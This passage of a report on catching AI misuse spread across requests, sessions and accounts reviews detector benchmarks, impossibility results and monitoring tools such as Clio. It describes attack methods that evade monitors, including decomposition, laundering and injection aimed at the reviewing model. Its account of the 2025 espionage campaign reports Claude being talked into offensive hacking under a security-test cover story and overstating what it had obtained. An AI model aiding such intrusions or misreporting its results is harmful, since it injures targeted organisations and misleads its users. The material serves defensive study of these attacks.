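The researchers then tested whether detectors could tell parts of these refused questions from parts of ordinary WMDP questions. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

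| Detector | What it reads | AUC for jailbreaks | AUC for split questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | One request | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on similar attacks | One request | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on similar attacks | A user's history | – | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | One request | – | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | A user's history | – | 0.86 |

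Jailbreaks were easier to spot than parts of a split question. History helped the trained filter only slightly but helped the larger general model a lot, probably because that model reasons better about a long list of requests.

For each user, the defence keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests rather than the most recent ones. This matters when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a user has sent 400 requests, 20 of them harmful. The last 30 would contain one or two harmful requests on average. If suspicion scores follow bell curves that fit an AUC of 0.76, the 30 most suspicious would contain about six. Even so, Brown and colleagues found that false alarms rose sharply for every detector when harmful requests were a small share of a user's history.

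Under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUC of 0.86 would catch only about a fifth of harmful users at a false-positive rate of 1%. The "users" were also random samples of requests. In the longest histories, half of the 400 requests could be harmful. No single question had nearly that many parts, so the harmful requests must have come from many different questions. The test therefore shows that a detector can recognise a history with many slightly suspicious requests, but not that it can tell when several requests belong to one task.

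### Twenty-six attacks on agents

Azarafrooz's test set, CSTM-Bench, comes closer to addressing that question because each of its 26 scenarios contains one planned attack spread over multiple sessions. The attacks are all of different types, including gradual prompt injection, theft of login details and collusion between agents, and they combine sessions in four ways.

| Name | How the sessions combine |
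|---|---|
| Accumulate | Each session builds on the one before |
| Compose | Pieces that look unrelated form an attack only when someone puts them together |
| Launder | Sensitive material passes through a harmless-looking form, such as a summary, and loses its link to the source |
| Inject on reader | Harmless-looking messages, read together, form an instruction to the model that reviews them |

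The burglar's questions are an example of composing. The last method works only against a detector that reads several sessions together, so giving a detector a longer record can also create a new weakness.

Each scenario involves one of seven kinds of agent, whose written rules define what counts as a violation. For instance, the customer-support agent may discuss products, orders and accounts but must not reveal internal systems. There are 26 attacks, 14 scenarios of harmless work, and 14 harmless scenarios that resemble attacks, two for each kind of agent. In one type of lookalike, a long run of routine approvals ends with a request for one more. In the other, separate agents each receive half of an instruction, which looks like coordination but breaks no rule.

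All three detectors used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The first read each session alone and flagged the scenario if any session looked wrong. The second read the full log of every session. The third read a buffer of at most 50 entries, chosen largely for how surprising they were. Azarafrooz then made a harder second set by having another Claude model reword sessions that the first detector had flagged, while keeping what each contributed to the attack.

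| What the judge read | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, second set | False alarms, plain work | False alarms, lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Buffer of up to 50 entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The first set hardly tests detection across sessions, since the session-by-session judge, which never saw two sessions together, caught every attack. Some of those catches may have been lucky, as it also flagged nine of the 14 lookalikes. In the second set, it missed 12 attacks, five of which the full-log judge caught. But the full-log judge missed six attacks that the session-by-session judge caught. The harmless sessions seem to have made the suspicious ones look like noise, which fits Anthropic's warning that accuracy falls as the context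 window fills. The judge didn't run out of space, since no log filled more than 15% of the window.

The buffer did best on the second set, where it caught seven attacks that the full-log judge missed and missed one that the full-log judge caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the advantage is plausible but not certain. Its cause is also unclear. Each attack scenario contains only 22 to 40 messages, fewer than the buffer's 50 entries, so discarding messages to make room can't explain the advantage. The buffer also merged similar entries, and its judge had different instructions from the full-log judge, so either difference may have contributed.

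Azarafrooz wrote the attack plans by hand and had language models write the conversations, so this set is synthetic as well. He describes the results as directional because he used few scenarios and a single family of models. Half of the scenarios are attacks, which makes detection much easier than it would be in real traffic.

### Two worlds with the same traffic

In CSTM-Bench, the detector knows which sessions to read together. Suppose instead that the burglar's three questions reach the provider from three accounts with no visible connection. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a burglar who controls all three accounts with three strangers who send the same messages in the same order and at the same times. The two cases differ only in whether anyone combines the answers, which happens where the provider can't observe it.

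Let $x$ be everything the provider can observe, and let $M = 1$ mean that the monitor flags the requests. Then

$$P(M=1 \mid x, \text{one coalition}) = P(M=1 \mid x, \text{independent users})$$

The left side is the monitor's detection rate on this traffic and the right side is its false-positive rate, so the monitor can't combine a high detection rate with a low false-positive rate. If it flags 90% of such trios and only one in 1,000 is a coalition, then for every 1,000 trios it will wrongly flag about 899 groups of strangers and have a 90% chance of catching the one coalition.

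The proof goes request by request. The monitor receives the same first message in both worlds, so it makes the same decision, provided its random choices are also the same. Its record is then identical when the second message arrives, and the same argument applies to every later message. Embeddings, summaries and suspicion scores don't help, because the monitor computes them from the same traffic. A better language model would interpret the questions more accurately but would still have no information about where the answers went. In Wald's test, the likelihood ratio stays at 1.

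This argument is sound, but it shows only that a coalition of attackers and a group of unrelated users can produce identical traffic, not how often they do. Real coalitions may tend to ask their questions closer together, or in a more suggestive order, than strangers would, and a monitor can use any such difference.

### What it costs to block anyway

The provider could stop the burglar without identifying him by refusing to answer one of his questions, whoever asks it. Suppose that in a month 1,000 honest customers ask about vans, 400 about the collection desk and 50 about public holidays. Refusing the holiday question every time would stop the burglar and leave the fewest honest customers, 50, without an answer. Refusing it half the time would halve both his chance of success and the number of honest customers left without an answer.

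Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove that no monitor can do better than this under certain conditions. The attacker gets one try at each part, no request serves two tasks, and nothing visible distinguishes an attacker's request from an honest one for the same thing. If $B$ is the expected number of honest requests the monitor blocks, and $D$ is the number of honest requests for the least popular necessary part, added up over all the tasks, the lowest possible attack success rate is

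$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{B}{D}\right)$$

In their main data, $D$ is 1,998 out of 11,393 honest requests, so stopping every attack would mean refusing 17.5% of honest requests. A provider that refuses only 1% of them would still let about 94% of attacks succeed.

The result changes if honest users keep their accounts. A monitor can then trust familiar accounts and refuse the most sensitive requests from new ones. In the most favourable case tested, this stopped every attack while blocking about 0.8% of honest requests. But with the limit on blocked honest requests set at 1%, attacks succeeded 37% of the time when attackers had two tries at each part, and 92% of the time when they had sixteen.

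Some of that increase arises because the researchers count every refusal separately, so an honest user who retries and gets sixteen refusals counts as sixteen blocked requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues also give a version that counts each blocked piece of honest work once, however many times the user tried, and in that version extra tries don't change the trade-off. A provider may reasonably care more about how many people never get an answer than about how many refusals it sends.

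The researchers began with 500 synthetic programming tasks in cybersecurity, which they ran only on their own machines. They kept tasks that two commercial models refused outright and that a local model could complete only with answers to separate, acceptable requests. Of these, 91 had enough honest requests for each part to make a fair comparison. Language models wrote those honest requests too. The unrelated background traffic included 1.2 million requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

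A usable defence could block at most 1% of honest requests for the same parts and 0.5% of background requests. On tasks similar to those used to develop the defences, the best defence within these limits reduced attack success from 100% to 97.6%. An adaptation of the clustering monitor described earlier blocked nothing at its permitted setting. A policy with a perfect list of which requests serve which tasks stopped every attack, but only by blocking 22% of the honest requests for the same parts. A policy that also had information on who would combine the answers could stop every attack without blocking anyone else, so the missing information is about people rather than the meaning of requests.

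These experiments measure the consequences of the assumption, not whether it is true. The researchers assigned the attacker's role evenly among equivalent requests, so by design a monitor could do no better than chance at identifying which were the attacker's. They acknowledge that public data doesn't show who pools answers, and that their groupings of honest users are test conditions, not estimates of real traffic.

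The burden on honest users also depends on how common these honest requests are. On task types that the defences had not met before, with as many honest requests for each part as attack requests, the best permitted defence cut attack success to about 40% with one try, but 84% with five. With about eleven times as many honest requests, attack success stayed above 99% even with one try. If only 0.06% of honest traffic asks for the sensitive parts, as in one of the simulations, the policy with the perfect list would stop every attack while blocking about 0.016% of honest traffic. Sun, Zhao and colleagues object that this average understates the burden, because the refusals all fall on the people whose work needs those answers. That is true, but Anthropic accepted a similar burden when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

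### TwinGate's case for detection

Four months earlier, Bowen Sun, who also led the study of unlinkable identities, had published a more hopeful result with other colleagues. *TwinGate* assumes that the provider has only a stream of text, without account information or network addresses. The recall of more than 76% and the false-positive rate below 0.2% mentioned earlier come from this setting.

To teach the system which parts belong together, the researchers trained its embedding model on complete harmful tasks as well as their parts. When a new request arrives, the system first looks for an earlier one with nearly the same ordinary meaning and, if it finds one, repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise it computes the trained embedding $z_t$ and blocks the request if

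$$\max_{j<t}\,(z_t \cdot z_j) > \tau$$

where $z_j$ runs over all earlier requests in the store and $\tau$ is a threshold. One close match is enough. In the warehouse example, the question about vans would get through, and the system would block the question about the collection desk if training had taught it that the two serve the same purpose.

An aim counts as caught if the system blocks at least one of its parts. In one test, the first block came at part 2.65 on average, so an attacker would usually get one or two answers first. Requiring three close matches before a block reduced recall from 77% to 51% and delayed the first block.

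In the test most relevant to probing, which used live attacks by an automated program, *TwinGate* reduced the program's success rate from 99% to 9%, and to no more than 18% when the attacker knew the design. Extra attempts hardly helped. Sun and colleagues explain that the program's failed attempts stayed in the store and made later ones easier to recognise. Most of the defences in this report, by contrast, do not retain a failed attempt or do not connect it with the next one.

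The data is again largely synthetic, but there is much more of it. It contains about 8,700 harmful aims from publicly available safety tests, 250,000 harmless aims and 600,000 unrelated harmless requests. Three language models split the aims into parts. The researchers kept a harmful aim only if the split attack had worked, so the set contains attacks that a filter for single requests would miss. When they excluded one model's attacks from training and tested on those attacks, performance fell only slightly, though attacks planned by people might differ more from the training data.

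### Whether the two results conflict

The results are mathematically consistent. *TwinGate* would block three strangers as often as a burglar if they sent exactly the same requests. Its low false-positive rate is an average over harmless requests, which came mostly from general collections of instructions, and few of them, if any, asked for the same pieces an attacker would want. If 0.1% of harmless requests did ask for such pieces and the system blocked half of them, that would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, which could still be below 0.2%.

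The disagreement is about which honest users matter and how many there are. *TwinGate* provides good evidence that a monitor can recognise parts of a harmful task when few honest people ask for them, while the later study provides good evidence that doing so has serious drawbacks when many do. A provider might therefore expect better results for an obscure combination of biology questions than for ordinary programming help, although neither study measured how common such requests are in a real service.

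Sun, Zhao and colleagues also tested *TwinGate* directly and found no setting within their limits that blocked anything. Settings that met only the limit for matching honest requests blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary background traffic. This is weaker evidence against the system than it seems, because the test used the published version without retraining it, and the initial run gave it only the first 64 tokens of requests that typically exceeded 1,000. After the researchers fixed the truncation, the system could distinguish sensitive requests from background traffic fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78. But almost every sensitive request, honest or not, closely matched an earlier one, so no threshold usefully separated the honest ones from the rest.

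### Evidence that would link the accounts

To distinguish a coalition of accounts from unrelated users whose activity looks the same, a provider needs evidence that is more likely in one case than the other, such as a shared payment card. Suppose, with invented figures, that one trio of accounts in 1,000 is a coalition, and that 30% of coalitions use one card for all their accounts, compared with 0.01% of unrelated trios. Finding a shared card raises the chance of a coalition from 0.1% to about 75%, while finding none lowers it only to about 0.07%.

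Linking accounts by payment card requires the provider to keep payment details alongside people's questions, and it excludes anyone who can't pay by card. Families and small firms share cards, so some matches will be false. Comparing network addresses takes less effort from users but gives weaker evidence, since a whole office may share one address. Checking identity documents would link accounts more reliably, and Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that providers could eventually use the customer checks that banks already perform. But someone who wants to ask privately about an illness or a violent partner may decide not to ask if they have to prove their identity first.

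Sun, Zhao and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as another possibility. A trusted body checks a person once, and the person can then prove this to a provider without giving a name. If each person can use only a few credentials, it becomes difficult to open a new account after every refusal. The provider learns less about its users, but someone still has to run the checks, and people without documents remain shut out.

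All these measures work best against one person with several accounts. They do little against three real people who each use their own account and share the answers afterwards. Evidence of how the answers are used would cover that case too. If an agent combines the answers using tools that the provider runs, the provider may be able to detect this in the tool records, but it would have to inspect its customers' work as well as their questions.

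A provider can also stop trying to link requests and give sensitive answers only to people it has approved, as OpenAI does for some security professionals. This avoids storing everyone's requests, but honest users who don't want to register lose access. *TwinGate* needs considerable storage because it has no accounts to rely on and must store requests from everybody. One 40-gigabyte processor holds about six million requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second. Sun and colleagues found that the system worked nearly as well when its store could hold only a quarter as many entries as there were requests, partly because it merges similar ones. They recommend limiting the store for privacy as well as cost.

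Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that each new account takes an attacker time to set up and may itself look unusual. They consider detection by account a useful starting point, and cite the 2025 espionage campaign in which Anthropic identified and banned the accounts involved.

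## Campaigns that providers found in their own records

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude and traced it to a spying operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group that the company believes, with high confidence, was backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

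### How the spies used Claude

People chose the targets, and a program they had built passed most of the remaining work to Claude. Claude mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value. A person approved the main steps, such as moving from finding weaknesses to exploiting them. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six of these decisions per hacking campaign.

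Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of the requests, but it doesn't define the unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours on a break-in and a person spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people did roughly 1–14% of the work in these examples.

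The day after publishing its announcement, the company also corrected the peak speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. No person can work that fast, so speed is a useful warning sign, although plenty of legitimate software is just as fast.

### What Claude missed

The attackers told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive testing. They also split each attack into tasks that looked legitimate separately, as in a decomposition attack. Anthropic writes that the attackers had to convince Claude to take part, so it may have refused at first. But Anthropic doesn't describe a particular refusal or say how many attempts the persuasion took, so the case doesn't show whether Claude became warier as the attackers persisted. Anthropic also doesn't mention Claude ever connecting the tasks and objecting.

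Splitting the work explains only part of this failure. According to Anthropic, the instances of Claude that carried out single tasks lacked the wider malicious context. But Claude also divided the work among other instances, resumed operations over several days, and wrote files that tracked stolen passwords and the progress of each attack. Some instances probably had a lot of evidence in their context windows. The cover story presumably explains the rest of the failure, because an authorised security test produces much the same files. Claude needed to know whether the targets had agreed to the test, and it couldn't learn that from the tasks themselves.

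A single supposed security firm was testing technology companies and government agencies in several countries at once, and the number of targets might have raised doubts. But Claude worked on each target in a separate context, so no single session would necessarily have shown how many there were.

Claude's mistakes hindered the attackers, as they would have hindered a legitimate user. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret information it had discovered, so the attackers had to check its results.

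### What Anthropic noticed, and when

Anthropic says that the role-play hid the attack for long enough to let the campaign begin, but that the attackers' sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic could examine that activity across accounts.

After the campaign was detected in mid-September, investigators spent ten days working out its extent. They banned accounts as they identified them, so the last bans probably came in late September. They also notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The company made the case public on 13 November.

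Anthropic gives no date for the first activity, so the delay before detection could have been days or months. The ten days measure only how long Anthropic took to respond. Anthropic caught the attacker, which counts as a detection if one counts attackers instead of attempts, but some of the break-ins had probably succeeded by then.

The company explains little about how its investigators connected the separate sessions, and doesn't give the number of accounts or the signals that linked them. It cites request volumes and activity patterns as evidence that Claude was working largely alone, and says that the team used Claude extensively to analyse the data. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks, began to prototype earlier detection of autonomous attacks, and worked on new ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. These changes suggest that its existing methods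 had been too slow for this kind of campaign.

### Doubts about the report

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other defenders search their systems for the same attacker. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported that he saw nothing in it that defenders could act on. Anthropic's Jacob Klein replied that the company had shared such indicators with technology firms. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same criticism, noting that the best incident reports usually include this evidence.

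Others doubted that Claude had done so much by itself. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes one researcher who called the announcement a marketing stunt, and another, Dan Tentler, who did not believe that the attackers could get results from the models that nobody else could get. One reason the sceptics give in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* is that, in their experience, agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human help. That objection is weaker now because agents complete much longer tasks. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking.

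The complaint about missing evidence has held up better. Sharing indicators privately may protect the targets, but outsiders still can't check the attribution, the 80–90% figure or the extent of the campaign. A start date and the number of accounts would have been more useful for assessing detection than the share of work done by Claude. The case is good evidence that a provider can find such a campaign in its records, but without those details it is hard to tell how quickly.

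Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a rival's model by sending it millions of requests and keeping the answers. Most of these requests need no jailbreak, so this isn't strictly adversarial probing. But to stop it, a provider has to link requests that look harmless alone, often across accounts that the competitor opened to avoid notice.

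Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The table lists the evidence Anthropic cites against each company.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
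| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

A shared payment card can show that two accounts belong together without revealing who controls them, but a match with an employee's public profile can identify a company from a single account. Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies told it they had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

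The content of the prompts was further evidence. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data, which any business might want. But hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A monitor that groups similar requests can detect this much more easily than the burglar's three questions about the warehouse, because the copying only works with a large number of prompts.

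A campaign spread across many accounts can look ordinary in each one. In June 2026 Anthropic told two US senators that people affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is unremarkable for a programmer. The traffic was probably uneven, but a per-account limit high enough to avoid affecting busy, honest customers might have missed many of these accounts.

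Bans alone did little, because the companies bought access from resellers that replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. This resembles the proxy problem in port-scan detection, except that the reseller mixed the traffic deliberately. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

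Anthropic competes with these companies, used the disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China, and kept the metadata private. In written testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure the most detailed of those from the three leading American companies, and described the 16 million interactions as ones that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". That wording is right because, although the shared payments and timing are strong grounds for linking accounts, nobody outside Anthropic has been able to test the count or measure how many legitimate accounts it includes.

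### The American advisory and the Chinese replies

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory on distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have systematically copied American models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that the government directed them.

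The advisory describes traffic that no single provider could fully track. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the companies spread requests across accounts, models and platforms, and used outside services that obscure who sent them. Moonshot AI allegedly drew on 18 American models. The Next Web reports that when a provider blocked one route, the traffic automatically switched to another. Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that the agencies also describe teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk. This creates the opposite problem to multiple accounts, because one account's history then contains several people's work.

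Chinese officials rejected the accusations. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. The Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and said distillation is a common, neutral practice that American companies also use, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry had responded similarly in July to accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

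None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. DeepSeek had earlier said that its V3 model used naturally occurring web data and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*.

The Ministry of Commerce is right that distillation is common. That is a fair answer to the charge that the technique is itself an attack, but not to the charge that the companies used fraudulent accounts to get around the providers' terms. The advisory adds an official source for the second charge, though the agencies may have relied partly on records that the American companies had already described.

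The agencies also suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to find out. Decoy answers to suspected jailbreakers carry the same risk, but when providers target distillers, a false link between accounts could affect thousands of customers at once.

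### Clio and the grouping of conversations

A company needs some way to condense millions of conversations before it can find a pattern in them. Anthropic has described two tools for this, although it hasn't said whether its investigators used either in the espionage case. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, which shows analysts what large numbers of people are using Claude for.

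Clio uses a language model to summarise each conversation in a sample, for example by stating what the user wanted, and then groups the summaries by their embeddings. Another model titles and describes each group and arranges the groups into broader categories. Analysts see the groups on a map, which they can colour by measures such as the share of requests that Claude refused. A group with many refusals would be a natural place to look for probing.

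To protect privacy, Clio normally discards any group that comes from only a few accounts, which would remove a persistent individual like the man in the shop example. For safety investigations, Anthropic keeps these groups, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

In one such investigation, Clio grouped conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt to start sexual role-play. People reviewed these groups before acting, and Anthropic said it did not ban anyone automatically because of a Clio group alone.

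Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known subjects. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, and 84% in a similar test with harmful subjects. These figures measure how well Clio sorts conversations, not how many campaigns it finds. They also compared Clio's groups with the verdicts of Anthropic's safety classifiers, and found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on job applications and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

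Tamkin and colleagues don't report how long Clio takes to run, but they estimate that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, so a million would have cost about $490. At that price a company could run Clio often, but each run analyzes stored conversations, whereas the clustering monitor described earlier can refuse a request as it arrives.

Sampling detects large campaigns more reliably than small ones. If Clio read a random 1% of the shop's conversations, it would have less than a 2% chance of including two or more of the man's twenty. The same sample would include about 200 conversations from a campaign of 20,000. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

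### Summaries of one user's activity

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for examining fewer people more closely. Anthropic developed it after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer, because only the wider pattern of activity would show whether an action such as clicking a button on a website was part of an honest software test or a scheme to defraud advertisers.

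The tool first uses a language model to reduce each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a summary of a few hundred tokens. Each summary records what the user wanted and any real-world effects. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on that user's activity. The report assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions, so that a human reviewer can check the originals before warning or banning anyone.

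This design is promising for detecting someone who probes from one account. Unlike compaction, it keeps a separate summary of each attempt until the second stage, when the model can compare them. It would help much less if the attempts came from twenty accounts, or if all of the shop's customers shared one account.

The tool also caught attempts to buy materials for explosives, which its instructions did not specifically mention. Human reviewers judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the activity was harmful. Sumers and colleagues found the second-stage reports highly reliable in practice, but they don't give a recall or false-positive rate for them or report how long the process takes. Apart from known testers, the worst activity they had found was a little advertising spam, so the tool had faced few serious attackers by then.

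### What the records leave out

Published cases include only attackers that providers caught. For example, Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or investigators had found them. Such a collection is useful for studying known attackers, but it can't be used to estimate recall because it excludes anyone whom both the safeguards and the investigators missed.

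Both tools need stored text. In 2024 Anthropic excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements from Clio, even for safety investigations. Its newer 30-day retention rule for its most capable models narrows this gap, but 30 days can still be too short. The campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba lasted 45 days, so by the last day a 30-day record would no longer have included the first 15 days, unless someone had already flagged them. An attacker who makes one attempt a month would leave only one or two on record at any time.

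Providers have no record of what a model does on an attacker's own machine. In a decomposition attack, the provider of a stronger model may therefore see only the parts that look innocent. Extraction, which means building a model from another model's copied outputs, may make this worse. Anthropic argues that such models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and if their developers release them publicly, anyone with suitable hardware can run them unmonitored.

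Attackers who move between companies leave each with an incomplete record. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the attackers' use of Claude in the espionage campaign. Someone refused twice by each of two providers might look fairly innocent to both, like a prober who divides requests among several accounts. If the companies shared their records, they would see all four refusals but would still have to establish that the same person made the requests.

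### Sharing between companies

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies have begun sharing information on extraction attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Anthropic says it also gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The September advisory called for more of this sharing among companies, the US government and allied countries.

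Other companies' observations supported some of Anthropic's attributions, which is the best evidence that sharing information between companies helps. But detection is still limited when accounts can't be linked, and most people who probe a shop's chatbot will never do enough to attract an industry group's attention.

Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful. An honest customer wrongly linked to a campaign by one company could lose access to several, and might struggle to appeal if none of them explained where the accusation came from. Companies could reduce this risk by examining an account when a partner warns them about it, but requiring evidence from their own records before banning it.
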